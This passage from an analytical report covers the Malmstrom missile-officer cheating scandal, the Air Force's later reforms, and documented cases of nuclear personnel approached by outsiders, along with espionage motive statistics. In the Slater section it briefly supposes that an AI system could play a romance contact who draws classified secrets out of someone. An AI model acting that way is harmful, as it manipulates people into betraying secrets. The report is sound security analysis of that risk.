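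When an alert goes well nothing happens, so one careful officer looks much like another. Fujii-Takamoto argues that supervisors could therefore tell officers apart only by their mistakes and test scores. The best scorers could become instructors or evaluators, which meant fewer alerts and a better chance of promotion. Tom Bowman, NPR's Pentagon reporter, said in WFAE's *9 Missile Commanders Fired, Others Disciplined In Air Force Scandal* that getting an instructor's job took "absolute perfection" on the tests. Boredom therefore contributed to the cheating indirectly, because uneventful shifts gave officers few ways to stand out besides test scores and a good reason to want a job above ground.

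Getting a perfect score every month without cheating is very hard. If an officer has a 95 percent chance of getting each question right, in line with the average on the retest, the chance of a perfect score on 30 questions is about one in five, and the chance of getting all 90 right in a month is about one in a hundred. Officers had study materials for the monthly tests and probably did better on them than on the retest. But even at 99 percent per question, an officer would have a perfect month only two times in five. Most of them needed a colleague's answer to just one or two questions.

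The commanders were under pressure too. They thought a high average showed that their unit was ready for inspection, and a failed inspection could end a commander's career. Holmes concluded that senior leaders had demanded a "zero defect" culture that nobody could achieve. That culture also led leaders to micromanage. Wilson described launch officers calling a squadron or group commander for permission to make decisions that a lieutenant or captain should have made alone.

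These same commanders missed two years of cheating. Some told investigators they stayed out of classrooms because they thought their presence was disruptive. The squadrons also had almost no officers ranked between the captains on the crews and the lieutenant colonels in charge. One former launch officer told Fujii-Takamoto that junior officers could outnumber their squadron's leaders by as much as 17 to one. Holmes found that, with nobody slightly older to turn to, crews were loyal to one another rather than to their leaders or the organization.

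The line between helping and cheating was also unclear. Officers worked in pairs in the capsule but had to take the tests alone, and crew commanders felt responsible for their less experienced deputies. Senior leaders took each test as a group before the crews did, to check that it was reasonable, and crews suspected them of helping one another. Holmes wrote that leaders pressed for high scores while tacitly accepting that crew commanders and proctors would "take care of" people who might fall short.

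### The four "librarians"

Four launch officers, whom investigators called "the librarians," supplied most of the answers. They sent the material as texts and photographs, and one message contained a picture of a classified answer. Wilson said that three of the four were also under investigation for drugs. Fujii-Takamoto, citing Holmes's report, says that one was under investigation for drugs and three for sharing classified material.

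All four hired lawyers at the start. Lowther told Burns that Holmes's team could not interview them, so the public accounts do not include their explanation. Wilson thought that people in the ring believed they were helping someone. They may also have enjoyed being useful, or expected favors in return. The missing explanation is a serious gap for a study of influence, because the motives of the people who did most to spread the answers are the least clear.

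More is known about the officers who received the answers. Lowther wrote that they wanted perfect scores to get ahead and to avoid punishment. Nobody had to persuade them of anything about the Air Force or the mission to get them to accept the answers.

### A few bad officers or a bad system

Wilson told reporters that a "handful of people" were at the root of the affair, and that it would probably never have happened without the four. In his resignation letter, Stanley blamed the "extraordinarily selfish actions" of officers in charge of terrible weapons. Two findings support this view. The four men were at the center of the messages, and investigators found no evidence of cheating at Minot or F. E. Warren.

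Investigators did not look as hard at the other bases. Wilson said that the Air Force had asked every launch officer about compromised test material, and that nobody outside Malmstrom had reported any. Investigators did not search phones at the other bases because they had found no messages linking those bases to the cheating. But nobody had reported cheating at Malmstrom either before evidence of it turned up on a phone. Each base also wrote its own monthly tests, so Malmstrom's answers would have been useless elsewhere. The Malmstrom ring would therefore not have spread to other bases, even if officers at Minot were sharing answers of their own.

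There is also good evidence that the cheating began before the four. Tony Carr, a retired Air Force officer, told the Associated Press that three-quarters of the accused were lieutenants, who were more likely to have picked up the habit than started it. One crew member told Holmes's team that the squadron's leaders were "just another generation of cheaters." Some squadron and group leaders admitted that only the method of cheating had surprised them.

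In the investigators' survey, 60.2 percent of respondents agreed at least somewhat that their squadron's leaders knew about improper behavior, and another 10.4 percent declined to answer. The Center for Public Integrity summarized this as 60 percent saying that leaders knew about the test sharing, which is more specific than the question. The survey also took place after the scandal broke, when anyone in trouble had a reason to say that their leaders had known. Holmes concluded that no commander had known about the specific methods used at Malmstrom. Both findings could be true if leaders suspected that people were helping each other and preferred not to find out how.

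Holmes's team held a discussion with 15 trainees at Vandenberg, the training base, and none of them wanted to be a missileer. The group was small, but the result fits the earlier survey at Minot, in which most launch officers had not chosen the job. Fujii-Takamoto blames a well-meant reform. The Air Force had tended to fill missile jobs with graduates who ranked too low to get their first choice. It then began assigning people from across the class rankings, including some who had worked hard for a different career. Holmes also found that instructors at Vandenberg had led some students to expect help with tests at their first base.

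Holmes was likely to find fault with the organization because he followed a model of human error by the psychologist James Reason, which traces accidents back to decisions by managers. Fujii-Takamoto thinks Holmes should have gone further, since the commanders in 2013 had inherited a force that the Air Force had neglected for almost 25 years. Lowther also points to long-term cuts in money and staff, and to a mission that seemed less important after the Soviet Union collapsed. These explanations are plausible, but they apply to all three bases, so they cannot explain why the case came to light at Malmstrom.

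The demand for perfect scores best explains why so many officers wanted the answers, and the tolerance of "help" explains why few thought cheating was outrageous. The answers spread so widely because the four officers shared them by phone. Wilson may be right that this ring depended on those four, but without them everyone else would still have had the same reasons to cheat. He partly accepted this at the same briefing, when he called the "perfection is the standard" culture a systemic problem.

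### The "rot" email at Minot

Nine months before the scandal, Lt. Col. Jay Folds, a commander at Minot, sent his crews an email about "rot in the crew force." The email followed low marks in recent inspections, including some marginal performances in the launch simulator. The base took 17 officers off alert for two months, and crews from other bases covered for them. The email leaked to the Associated Press in May 2013, and the Center for Public Integrity later obtained a full copy.

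Folds told his officers to stop questioning orders and to "crush any rules violators." He warned of consequences for anyone who kept bad-mouthing the work. He also told them to turn off their televisions, do better on tests and stop leaving blast doors open while they slept, which veterans told the Center for Public Integrity was common.

He also wrote that leaders had been handing things to the crews "on a silver platter" because they thought that was how to take care of them. Holmes later found the same combination at Malmstrom, where leaders demanded perfection but also let people bend the rules. The officer's account is useful evidence because he wrote it at Minot, before there was a scandal to explain. It does not show that anyone at Minot cheated, and one angry officer may not have spoken for the others.

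Not everyone thought the missile force was in crisis. A commentary in Time argued that missileers hold themselves to standards that may be unfairly high, and treat a bare pass as a failure. If so, some of the pressure for perfect scores came from the officers themselves. That is quite possible among ambitious people in their twenties, but it does not explain why commanders rewarded perfect scores.

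### Two years without a report

Dozens of officers at Malmstrom knew that others were cheating on tests about nuclear weapons. They had a duty under the PRP to report worrying behavior, but nobody told the commanders for about two years. "If one person had spoken up, this could have been very different," James said in March 2014. Holmes's team concluded that the cheating might never have been discovered without the drug inquiry, according to Newstalk KGVO's *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership*.

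Official reviews did not catch the cheating either. PBS NewsHour reported on an April 2013 review of the nuclear force, well over a year after the cheating began. Welsh had considered the review positive and saw no sign of a larger hidden problem. His spokeswoman later said he had understood it to be mainly about organization, not people's attitudes.

The officers who kept quiet probably took their cue from one another, because so many are unlikely to have stayed silent by chance. If, for example, 50 officers knew about the cheating without taking part, and each decided separately, with a one-in-ten chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody would speak up was about one in 200.

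Crew members who knew about the cheating had several reasons not to report it. Reporting a crewmate could wreck a friend's career, and James thought the Air Force's custom of looking after one's "wingman" sometimes led people into bad choices. Some may have accepted an answer themselves at some point. Others believed their leaders already knew, in which case a report would have changed nothing and made enemies. A year earlier, RAND had found people who similarly thought it was pointless to raise problems.

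This failure bears on outside influence because it weakens the safeguard of having a second officer in the capsule. The Malmstrom case showed that officers may notice a problem and say nothing, though many of them considered this one normal and fairly harmless. An officer who would never report a friend for cheating on a test might well report one for meeting a foreign agent. A friend's late-night conversations with a chatbot seem closer to the cheating, since they would probably look harmless too.

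### Colleagues compared with strangers

The cheating reached the last two stages of influence without any outsider's involvement. The Center for Public Integrity reported that ten officers had sent or received a classified answer by text without safeguards, which counts as disclosure. Dozens of officers broke the rules of their job or failed to report those who did. Even if colleagues could get officers to do this, a friendly stranger might not be able to.

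But the answers went to launch officers who had to take the same tests. Sending them classified material over an ordinary phone was a serious breach because someone else might intercept it, but the sender was not choosing to give a secret to an outsider. The officers also already knew one another, and some had spent whole days together underground. A stranger would have to earn their trust without that shared history and without test answers to offer.

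The rewards for cheating also came from the Air Force. Officers cheated to become instructors, win promotion or stay out of trouble, which only makes sense if they still cared about their standing in the force. Many of them may have been unhappy, but their cheating is poor evidence that they had turned against their employer.

Their loyalty to one another could even make it harder for an outsider to influence them. An officer with close friends on the crew might mention a strange new acquaintance to them long before telling a commander. If the friends thought something was wrong, they could persuade the officer to end the contact. But they might also help hide it, as they had hidden the cheating.

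The affair gave outsiders one opening, blackmail, because dozens of officers had a secret that could get them fired. That risk did not depend on the officers being lonely or bored. The public accounts give no sign that anyone outside the force found out and tried to use the secret.

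## What the Force Improvement Program changed, and conditions since

If working conditions caused the crews' grievances, better conditions should have eased them. The Air Force came close to testing this from 2014. Within about two years, it changed how launch officers trained, took tests, built careers and got medical care. But it made the changes together and had no reliable measure of morale for checking the results.

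### Airmen interviewing airmen

Lt. Gen. Wilson, the head of Global Strike Command, started the Force Improvement Program (FIP) in February 2014, within weeks of the discovery at Malmstrom. Junior people from the missile bases interviewed their peers and proposed solutions, an approach that Lowther traces to the Navy.

Pampe (2014), in *Force Improvement Program team moving forward*, put the team at 69 people from missile operations, maintenance, security, support and helicopter units, joined by Navy submariners and bomber personnel. They interviewed 835 airmen and collected 1,800 surveys. By Pampe's account, which the Air Force published, the 1,800 included surveys of leaders and families, though Lowther writes as if they were all additional airmen. Neither account gives the number of launch officers.

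On March 3 the teams briefed Wilson and Maj. Gen. Jack Weinstein, the new head of 20th Air Force, in person. "There's no filter; there's no in-between step," one team leader told Pampe. The two generals then spent a weekend reviewing nearly 350 recommendations, and Weinstein said he could count the rejected ones on two hands. Air Force Global Strike Command's *AFGSC continues progress on Force Improvement Program initiatives* put the approval rate at 98 percent, which is consistent with his account because it implies about seven rejections.

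In April seven more teams went to the bases to work out how to carry out the biggest approved recommendations, including new crew tours and an overhaul of the PRP. Lowther wrote in February 2015 that 98 percent of the recommendations "either have been or are being implemented," a figure that combined finished work with work that had barely begun.

Crews had complained that leaders did not listen and that people in the middle of the chain of command blocked bad news. The FIP's method addressed this complaint by bypassing those people. But its interviewers were colleagues who reported to the commanding general, so an officer with something serious to hide may have been less frank with them than with RAND. The FIP also did not look into misconduct, and it produced a list of problems and fixes, which cannot serve as a baseline for measuring morale later.

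### Tests and tours

The Air Force first made the monthly tests pass/fail and stopped using the scores to decide careers, according to Air Force News Service's *DOD, Air Force nuclear force reviews consistent with force improvement efforts*. Lowther found that by early 2015 an extra monthly session in the launch simulator had replaced the tests. Crews could make mistakes in these sessions without losing their qualification.

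Simulator sessions had been single four-hour events, the same for everyone. According to Air &amp; Space Forces Magazine's *Rebuilding the Missile Force* (2016), the standard by late 2016 was a 12-hour exercise in which six crews handed the alert over to one another. The command also moved formal evaluations from several times a year to a 15-to-18-month cycle.

These changes directly addressed the main motive for the cheating, because a perfect score no longer gave an officer any advantage. Officers still compete, since supervisors have to rank them somehow. Supervisors presumably now rely more on how crews perform in the simulator, where texted answers are much less useful.

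The next change was to the above-ground jobs that used to go to the best scorers. Under a scheme called "3 + 3," a launch officer spends three years on crew, first as a deputy and then as a crew commander, followed by three years as an instructor, evaluator or flight commander. Work as an instructor became the normal second step in a career instead of a prize for perfect scores. The scheme may be harder on officers who dislike alerts, since excellent scores can no longer get them out of the capsule early.

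For years, according to Chapman, a board reviewed missile officers at about the four-year point and moved many into other careers, whether or not they wanted to go. In 2016 Gen. Robin Rand, then head of Global Strike Command, set out to abolish the board. The plan was to bring in fewer new officers and keep them longer. With about 705 posts across the three bases and 160 new officers a year, the average officer could stay for roughly four and a half years. Cutting the intake to 102 a year, the target for 2021, would raise that average to about seven years.

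Longer careers could make officers either less or more open to outside influence. An officer with a future in the missile force has more to lose by breaking its rules, but one who resents the work would also spend more years doing it.

### People, pay and equipment

RAND and Holmes had both heard about staff shortages. Global Strike Command received funding for 1,102 more posts, and more than 700 of them went to 20th Air Force. Each missile squadron got back two assistant operations officers, who rank between the young crews and the lieutenant colonels in charge. A lieutenant with a problem can now talk to someone other than a crewmate or the commander.

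Commanders also began standing alerts themselves. Col. Stacy Jo Huser, who ran operations at Minot, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that these were real alerts, without a "babysitter." Crews got a guaranteed day off after each alert. Capt. Kristin Selvidge, who had served at Malmstrom since 2011, remembered the old leaders as so intimidating that junior officers were afraid to ask questions. She found their replacements more approachable and thought their time in the capsules earned them respect. Of the Air Force's changes, this best matches the complaint launch officers had pressed hardest with RAND, that telling a supervisor what bothered them was dangerous.

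The Air Force also approved extra pay and a medal, which 20th Air Force staff had requested without success in 2009 and 2010, according to Chapman. By 2016 crew members were getting an extra $75 to $300 a month, depending on how many alerts they stood beyond the standard seven. The sum is small, but one lieutenant told the magazine that it helped show "that our time is valuable."

Some of the new money went toward improving crews' everyday working conditions. The Air Force moved $160 million to the missile force in 2014 and used part of it to buy 95 four-wheel-drive trucks. Many of the old vehicles had more than 200,000 miles on them. Cleaners scrubbed capsules from top to bottom, in some cases for the first time since construction. Crews at Malmstrom got microwave ovens, refrigerators and exercise equipment underground. Yet in late 2016 a squadron commander at Minot was still sitting alert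 in a chair that he said was 50 years old.

### An easier visit to the doctor

Before the FIP, an airman could be automatically suspended under the PRP for an off-base dental appointment. Because of the FIP, commanders now treat people as fit for nuclear duty until there is a reason to think otherwise, and no longer suspend them just for having an appointment.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, examined these changes in *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017). Pentagon reviewers had found the reliability programs too complicated, and inspections so frequent and intrusive that units put more effort into preparing for them than into judging whether people were reliable. The Air Force has since centralized some of the paperwork. It also moved the guards who protect launch officers out of the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP), which still covers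 the officers themselves, and put them under its general standard for airmen who carry weapons.

This reform is relevant to outside influence because fear of suspension may have been a reason for officers to take a problem to a chatbot instead of a doctor. A launch officer with a toothache no longer has that reason, but one with depression still does to some extent, because he must still report treatment that could affect his reliability. The Air Force's announcements describe the new rule but don't cover whether officers now seek help sooner.

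### The two Pentagon reviews

During the same months, Defense Secretary Hagel learned of cheating in the Navy's nuclear program, which suggests that such cheating can happen without a posting on the northern plains. He ordered two wider reviews. Assistant Secretary of Defense Madelyn Creedon and Rear Adm. Peter Fanta led an internal one, and retired Gen. Larry Welch and retired Adm. John Harvey led an external one. (Welch had been Air Force chief of staff decades before Gen. Mark Welsh.) Both reviews found problems throughout the nuclear forces and blamed a lack of attention and resources.

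The reviews and a memorandum from US Strategic Command produced 175 recommendations. About 130 concerned the Air Force, and Air &amp; Space Forces Magazine reported that the FIP was already dealing with many of these. Lowther points out that a good number had also appeared in other reports over the previous decade. In a November 2014 Department of Defense statement, Hagel admitted that earlier reviews had lacked clear follow-up, and he set up a group of senior leaders to provide it.

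Welch's own record shows how easily a review can misjudge morale. He chaired a Defense Science Board task force that assessed the nuclear Air Force in 2011 and again in 2013. According to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Investigator praised Air Force's nuclear unit*, the 2011 report mentioned morale problems among missile crews, who felt that the rest of the Air Force neither understood nor respected their work. The 2013 report found "improved morale," according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Bottom Line*. The task force did its work for that report between April and December 2012, when the cheating at Malmstrom was already under way and Carey was asking for help.

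### Whether morale improved

Most people who described the missile force after the reforms thought it had become a better place to work. Lowther went back to all three bases a year after the cheating investigation, interviewed more than 50 people and found "a stark contrast." New launch officers were largely positive, but experienced ones were more wary because the next commander might move the money and people elsewhere, as had happened after the Cold War. The crew members who spoke to Air & Space Forces Magazine in 2016 were also mostly pleased, and Lt. Col. Russell Williford, who had designed the FIP's assessment of missile operations, said missileers "make friends for life."

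These accounts deserve some weight, especially Selvidge's, because she had served under both sets of leaders. But they come from serving officers who spoke under their own names, several of them commanders, and Williford was judging his own program. An unhappy lieutenant would have taken a risk by saying so in a magazine that his superiors read.

Other evidence from the first year is less cheerful. In November 2014, according to Chapman, the Air Force disciplined three senior missile officers:

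- It removed the second-in-command of the missile wing at F. E. Warren for abrasive treatment of subordinates.
- It reprimanded the head of operations at Minot for failing to protect the morale and well-being of his people.
- It removed a squadron commander at Minot in a case that involved discrimination or harassment, and in which missileers exposed to hazardous fumes had stayed on alert.

These cases may show that little had changed, that the Air Force had begun to punish leaders for things it used to overlook, or both. A lieutenant at Minot would have learned that his commander had behaved badly and that someone had finally acted on it.

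Higher retention does not by itself show that morale improved. The 2016 magazine article reported that more officers were staying in missile work, though it gave no figures. But by then the Air Force was creating posts for mid-career missile officers and ending the practice of forcing them out, so more would have stayed even if they felt exactly as they had in 2013. Judging morale from retention would require knowing how many officers chose to leave when they could have stayed.

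The Pentagon used a worse measure, surveys of "command climate" that commanders give to their units, to track progress on many of the 2014 recommendations. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2021) found the data unreliable for that purpose. Typing errors had assigned some units' answers to other units, some commanders had skipped the survey in some years, and the questions kept changing. Only 37 percent of Air Force personnel who received the survey between 2014 and 2019 responded, and it had no category for morale until 2020. Its designers had meant it to help commanders spot problems in their units, not to track morale over time.

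GAO also found that the Pentagon had split the 175 recommendations into 247 actions and closed 165 of them, or two-thirds, by May 2021. Officials said that most of the open actions concerned long-term equipment programs or needed more time before the results could be judged. An office can close an action on childcare or staffing without knowing whether it made anyone happier. In October 2022 the Pentagon told its components to check every year whether their measures were still suitable, and GAO accepted this as a fix.

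For the same audit, GAO interviewed guards at the nuclear bases, but not launch officers. Guards in the missile fields said their extra pay had been good for morale. They also described long hours and too few people to cover when a colleague was unavailable. Some were satisfied with their new cold-weather gear, while others were buying their own.

The Air Force does not appear to have published a later survey that uses RAND's burnout scale and reports launch officers' results separately. Even a repeat would now be hard to interpret. Officers stay four or five years on average, so most of those who stood alert in 2013 had left the crews by 2018, and the move to week-long tours in 2020 changed the job again. A lower burnout score in 2026 could reflect the FIP, the new schedule, or newer officers' lack of experience with the worse, older system.

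The Air Force fixed or eased most of the problems that crews had complained about. It is reasonable to think that this made them less aggrieved, at least for a while, but nobody outside the Air Force can say by how much. The 2013 findings are therefore a poor description of launch officers today, and nothing as detailed has replaced them.

### Drug cases and deaths at F. E. Warren

Bad news from the missile bases since the reforms has often concerned guards, though it is easily mistaken for news about launch officers. In 2018 the Associated Press reported that the Air Force had disciplined 14 airmen at F. E. Warren in a drug case centered on LSD, and that courts-martial had convicted six of them. Because the case involved guards, it is evidence that serious misconduct continued at a missile base after the FIP, but not evidence about launch officers' morale.

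In December 2025 the same base removed Lt. Col. Tyler Hiatt from command of a squadron that guards convoys and missile maintenance work. Stassis (2025), in *Security squadron commander relieved of duty after airmen fatalities*, reported that the removal followed several deaths connected with airmen from the base. Hiatt had asked to leave the post after what the base called a "professional disagreement" over his unit's actions. He said he could not carry out his duties and did not feel comfortable serving in the base's security group. The base would not explain further, so the public does not know whether the deaths were related to the disagreement.

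A squadron commander's request to leave under such circumstances suggests serious trouble among the guards. Launch officers share a building with some of these guards for days at a time and depend on them for protection, so the trouble probably affects the officers too. But the officers and guards have different jobs and leaders, and RAND had found wide gaps in morale between groups at the same bases.

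### Waiting for a new missile

In 2015 Lowther wrote that some observers would judge the Air Force's commitment to the missile force by how it handled the replacement for the Minuteman III, which crews still operate. The replacement, now called Sentinel, is badly late. In early 2024 its cost and schedule overruns grew large enough to require a formal notice to Congress and a Pentagon review. After the review, the Pentagon let the program continue.

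The trouble is mostly with the ground infrastructure. Hadley (2026) explains in *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos* that the Air Force had hoped to reuse much of the Minuteman infrastructure but found a lot of it too old or too expensive to upgrade. In 2025 it decided to dig 450 new silos instead. In October 2026 it began another environmental review because just over a quarter of the new sites may be on land it does not own.

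GAO reported that Sentinel's delays may require the Air Force to keep Minuteman III running through 2050, 14 years longer than planned. An Air Force spokesperson told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the 2050 date was not tied to those delays. The first Minuteman III missiles entered service in 1970 with an expected life of ten years, and officials have acknowledged that ground electronics could wear out.

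Crews could see Sentinel's delay as a broken promise. But the broken promises they complained of in 2013 came when the Air Force gave them little money or attention, and Sentinel is getting plenty of both. That difference may not matter to a lieutenant whose console fails during a shift, but it makes it harder to believe that nobody values the mission.

### Cancer and contaminated equipment

The old equipment also raises health concerns. Much of it dates from before the 1970s US ban on polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), toxic chemicals once common in electronics. Air Force documents record leaks and exposures inside launch control centers over many years (Slayton, 2026, *Air Force 'immediately' stops use of Minuteman III communications testers*). In 2023 the Air Force began a study of cancer among people who had worked around the missile bases. The findings, released in 2026, showed raised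 rates of Hodgkin lymphoma and testicular cancer.

The Air Force's own school of aerospace medicine found the raised rate, so the worry is no longer based only on rumor. But the rate does not establish whether PCBs or something else caused the cancers, and an individual officer cannot tell from it how much danger he is in.

*Contamination prompts Wyoming air base to halt Minuteman III communications testers* (Stassis, 2026) reports a new scare a few months later, in August 2026, when an airman at F. E. Warren came into contact with PCB residue on a kit for testing communications equipment during a routine inspection. Doctors found no ill effects. 20th Air Force then checked all its kits and found possible residue on three-quarters of them. By the end of the month, Global Strike Command had ordered units to stop using the kits and switch to a modern replacement. Full test results were not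 yet available when Slayton wrote.

The speed of that response is a good sign. Within weeks of someone reporting a problem, the command had checked the whole inventory and acted publicly. In the Minot case of 2014, by contrast, missileers exposed to fumes were left on alert. The difference is consistent with a force in which speaking up has become more worthwhile, though two incidents are too few to show a trend.

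Health is still an unusually awkward grievance for the Air Force to settle. Adding posts can shorten schedules and a new commander can be kinder, but neither can undo years of exposure. The Air Force also studied whether the work harmed the people it sent into the capsules, so an officer might reasonably want a second opinion from a civilian doctor, a veterans' group or a chatbot. Asking for one would not be disloyal, but to get a useful answer he would have to describe where he works and what he handles there, and he might say more about his job than he would in an ordinary conversation with a stranger.

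## Nuclear personnel who met an outside contact

Three documented cases help show how someone in a nuclear job behaves when a stranger takes an interest, which the cheating at Malmstrom cannot show because it involved no outsiders. The cases concern a general, a lieutenant and a civilian, and only the lieutenant served on a missile crew at the time.

| | Maj. Gen. Michael Carey, 2013 | Lt. Christopher Cooke, 1980–81 | David Slater, 2022 |
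|---|---|---|---|
| Job | Head of 20th Air Force | Deputy commander of a Titan II missile crew | Air Force civilian at US Strategic Command |
| Outsider | Two women from a hotel bar, and a cigar seller | The Soviet embassy | Someone on a dating site who claimed to be a woman in Ukraine |
| Who began the contact | Unclear | Cooke | Unclear, though Slater had gone to the site |
| Known grievance or need | Lack of support from his superiors, according to a colleague | None established | None stated |
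| Furthest stage reached | Contact | Disclosure of secrets, against his duty | Disclosure of secrets, against his duty |
| How it ended | Loss of his command and a letter of counseling | A court barred his court-martial | 70 months in prison |

### General Carey in Moscow

Eight months after he asked for the RAND study, Carey led an American delegation to Russia for a nuclear security exercise. The Air Force's inspector general later investigated his behavior there and wrote a 44-page report. Time's *Is This Any Way for a Nuclear-Armed U.S. Air Force General* reproduces the report's day-by-day summary.

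On July 15, 2013, over drinks in a Moscow hotel lounge, Carey complained that morale was lowest among his own people and that his superiors were not backing him. This account comes from a member of the defense secretary's office, who later filed the complaint that set off the investigation. Carey told the investigator that he did not remember the remark about his leaders and that he had recently described morale to Gen. Welsh, the chief of staff, as "solid," according to The Moscow Times' *Fired U.S. General Misbehaved in Russia, Investigation Says*. The investigators found him less credible than the other witnesses. If both accounts are right, the head of the missile force described morale more favorably to his boss than to his colleagues.

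The people who heard him complain were Americans, and he had not yet met the women. Around midnight he and a civilian colleague went to a rooftop bar at another hotel, where they met the two women. Military Times reported that both were from the United Kingdom. ABC News' *Nuclear Commander Was Drunk and Boorish on Trip to Russia* described one as British and the other as Russian, and reported that they said they worked for a British travel agency.

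The next evening, the women turned up at the restaurant where the delegation was eating. Carey had suggested the place because he wanted to see its Beatles cover band. He sat with the women, danced with one and stayed out until about 3 a.m. The inspector general noted that the women could easily have worked out that he was important, probably in the Air Force, and in Russia on official business. On the last night he sat up until about 4 a.m. with a lieutenant colonel and the woman who ran the hotel's cigar shop, who asked about physics and optics.

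Back home, Carey gave all three women's business cards to Air Force investigators. He told them it was odd to have met the same two women twice, and that he had been warned in training about people "trolling for information." He had evidently learned what to look for, but he did not leave. It is unclear when he became suspicious. If it was only on the way home, he had not knowingly taken a risk, but he was also slow to apply his training.

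The published findings don't show that the women worked for an intelligence service or that Carey told them any secrets. When he lost his command in October, the Air Force saw "no indication of criminal activity," according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carey Reassigned to Air Force Space Command*. The findings also don't connect his complaint about his leaders with his evenings out. Witnesses described him as drunk or drinking on every day of the visit, and alcohol explains his behavior at least as well as a grievance does.

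The case also differs from Malmstrom because a colleague reported Carey soon after the trip. She did not work for him, so she presumably had less to lose than a lieutenant would have had by reporting a crewmate.

### Lieutenant Cooke at the Soviet embassy

Cooke served on a Titan II crew at McConnell Air Force Base in Kansas. The Titan II was a large missile the Air Force retired in the 1980s. According to DHRA, a Defense Department personnel agency, he began to phone and visit the Soviet embassy in Washington "on his own volition" in late 1980 and offered classified information.

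*Cooke v. Orser*, a 1982 decision by the U.S. Court of Military Appeals, describes what happened next. In late April 1981, Air Force investigators told Strategic Air Command, which then ran the missile force, that they were suspicious of Cooke. They initially thought his visits were related to his political science studies, according to another of the court's opinions in the case. The command let him go on leave on May 2 and had agents follow him. Three days later it ordered them to pick him up. The Christian Science Monitor's *No spy charge to be filed in missile data transfer* placed his three visits in December and May, so he apparently went back while agents were watching him.

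Even after Cooke's arrest, a senior counterintelligence official thought he might be a naive student. The court summarized the official's reasoning as "spies just don't walk in the front door of the Soviet Embassy." But spies often did approach embassies. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans*, examined 209 people who committed espionage or related offenses after 1947. Of the 72 who began in the 1980s and whose first step is known, 28 started by contacting a foreign embassy.

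Agents questioned Cooke for about four days without a lawyer and assured him that they were not seeking a prosecution. On May 9 the command's chief lawyer told Cooke's newly assigned counsel that if Cooke disclosed everything and passed a polygraph, the Air Force would discharge him rather than prosecute him. Cooke then described further dealings with the Soviets, and the examiners concluded that he had passed, but the command decided to prosecute him anyway. The court ruled that this was so unfair that the Air Force could not court-martial him. The vote was 2 to 1, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Officer facing spy charge is ruled to have immunity*. The Justice Department had already declined to bring espionage charges. By then the Air Force had reportedly had to change targets and codes for its Titan missiles.

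He was never tried, so nobody had to prove why he did it, and his motives "were never fully established," according to DHRA's summary. He may have been bored, angry, short of money or curious. The record shows that no outsider had to win him over before he made an offer, and he disclosed information with no sign of attachment to the people he was dealing with.

His crewmates may have had no chance to stop him, because he made the visits on the other side of the country. Pairing officers in the capsule does little to prevent what one of them does on leave. The command's May 5 orders called for written statements from a cab driver and from the police officers posted at the embassy, which suggests that much of the early evidence had come from strangers in Washington, not colleagues in Kansas.

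### David Slater and the dating site

Slater retired from the Army as a lieutenant colonel at the end of 2020. In August 2021 he took a civilian job at Strategic Command, the headquarters in Nebraska that oversees US nuclear forces. The Justice Department's indictment, *United States of America vs. David Franklin Slater* (2024), lists seven courses on protecting information that he completed within days of signing a nondisclosure agreement. Two of them were about counterintelligence.

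From February to April 2022, Slater attended classified briefings on Russia's war against Ukraine while exchanging messages with someone who used a dating profile and claimed to be a woman living in Ukraine. This person regularly asked him for inside information and called him "my secret informant love." Slater sent classified information about military targets on March 28 and about Russian military capabilities on April 13. The material was classified up to the Secret level and concerned the war, not American nuclear weapons.

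The indictment quotes nine of the contact's messages and none of Slater's, so the only affection it shows is the contact's, and we can only guess at Slater's feelings. He kept up the exchange for about two months, which suggests that he valued it. But the indictment gives no motive and mentions no grievance against the Air Force or Strategic Command. His use of a dating site does not establish that he was lonely, since many people with friends and busy lives use such sites.

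Agents arrested him in March 2024, according to *‘My Secret Informant Love’* (2025), and in July 2025 he pleaded guilty to one count of conspiracy. Prosecutors dropped two other counts in return. That October, a federal judge in Lincoln sentenced him to 70 months in prison, a $25,000 fine and a year of supervised release, according to the Associated Press' *Retired US Army officer sentenced to nearly 6 years* (2025).

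Of the three cases, Slater's is the closest to the feared scenario, in which a warm and attentive outsider draws secrets out of someone. The exchange was in writing, so an AI system could now play the contact's part. But his circumstances were nothing like a missileer's. He was about 60, had finished one military career, and worked in a large headquarters rather than a capsule. He also may not have needed to change his mind about anything, because the contact claimed to live in a country that the United States was helping. He might have refused someone who asked for secrets on behalf of an enemy.

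### Disgruntlement among 209 offenders

Three cases are too few to show whether grievance usually plays a part. Herbig's study for a Defense Department research center covers many more. It includes Cooke, along with people who leaked secrets to the press, broke export controls, or tried to spy and failed. Coders read published accounts of each person, picked out a sole or main motive, and recorded any others. The figures below total her counts for 1947 to 2015.

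| Motive | Sole or main motive | Any part in the case |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 102 (49%) | 136 (65%) |
| Divided loyalties | 52 (25%) | 65 (31%) |
| Disgruntlement | 27 (13%) | 59 (28%) |
| Ingratiation | 19 (9%) | 40 (19%) |
| Coercion | 5 (2%) | 11 (5%) |
| Thrills | 2 (1%) | 25 (12%) |
| Recognition or ego | 2 (1%) | 27 (13%) |

Disgruntlement here means feeling betrayed, disappointed or resentful, usually over treatment at work, which is close to what a grievance means for a launch officer. It was the only motive for 11 people and the main one for 16 more. In all, it played some part for 59 people, or more than a quarter. Herbig's percentages are lower, at 15 to 17 percent depending on the period, because she divides by the number of motives instead of people.

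Money was much more common. In *Cold War Spies*, Taylor and Snow found that money was the primary motive in 55.4 percent of 139 cases. Herbig's figure for people who began spying before 1990 is almost the same, at 54 percent. The two studies must share many cases, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

Ingratiation, or trying to win someone's favor, may bear more directly on outside influence. It played a part for 6 of the 68 people who began before 1980, but for 22 of the 67 who began after 1989. One of the later group was Gregg Bergersen, a weapons analyst at the Pentagon. A businessman secretly working for China befriended him, paid for trips to Las Vegas and held out the prospect of a job. Herbig lists Bergersen's motives as money first, then pleasing his generous friend, and perhaps the recognition he expected from the new job. He was looking ahead to a second career,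 and her account does not mention a grudge against the Pentagon.

The share of people with some disgruntlement rose only from 25 to 30 percent over the same decades. If the growth in ingratiation is real, attachment to another person has become more common in these cases. But the most recent group also includes more kinds of offense, which could account for some of the change.

Most of the offenders whose start is known, 120 of 207, volunteered. Foreign intelligence services recruited 57, and friends or relatives recruited the other 30. Bored or isolated missile crews might still be easier than average to recruit.

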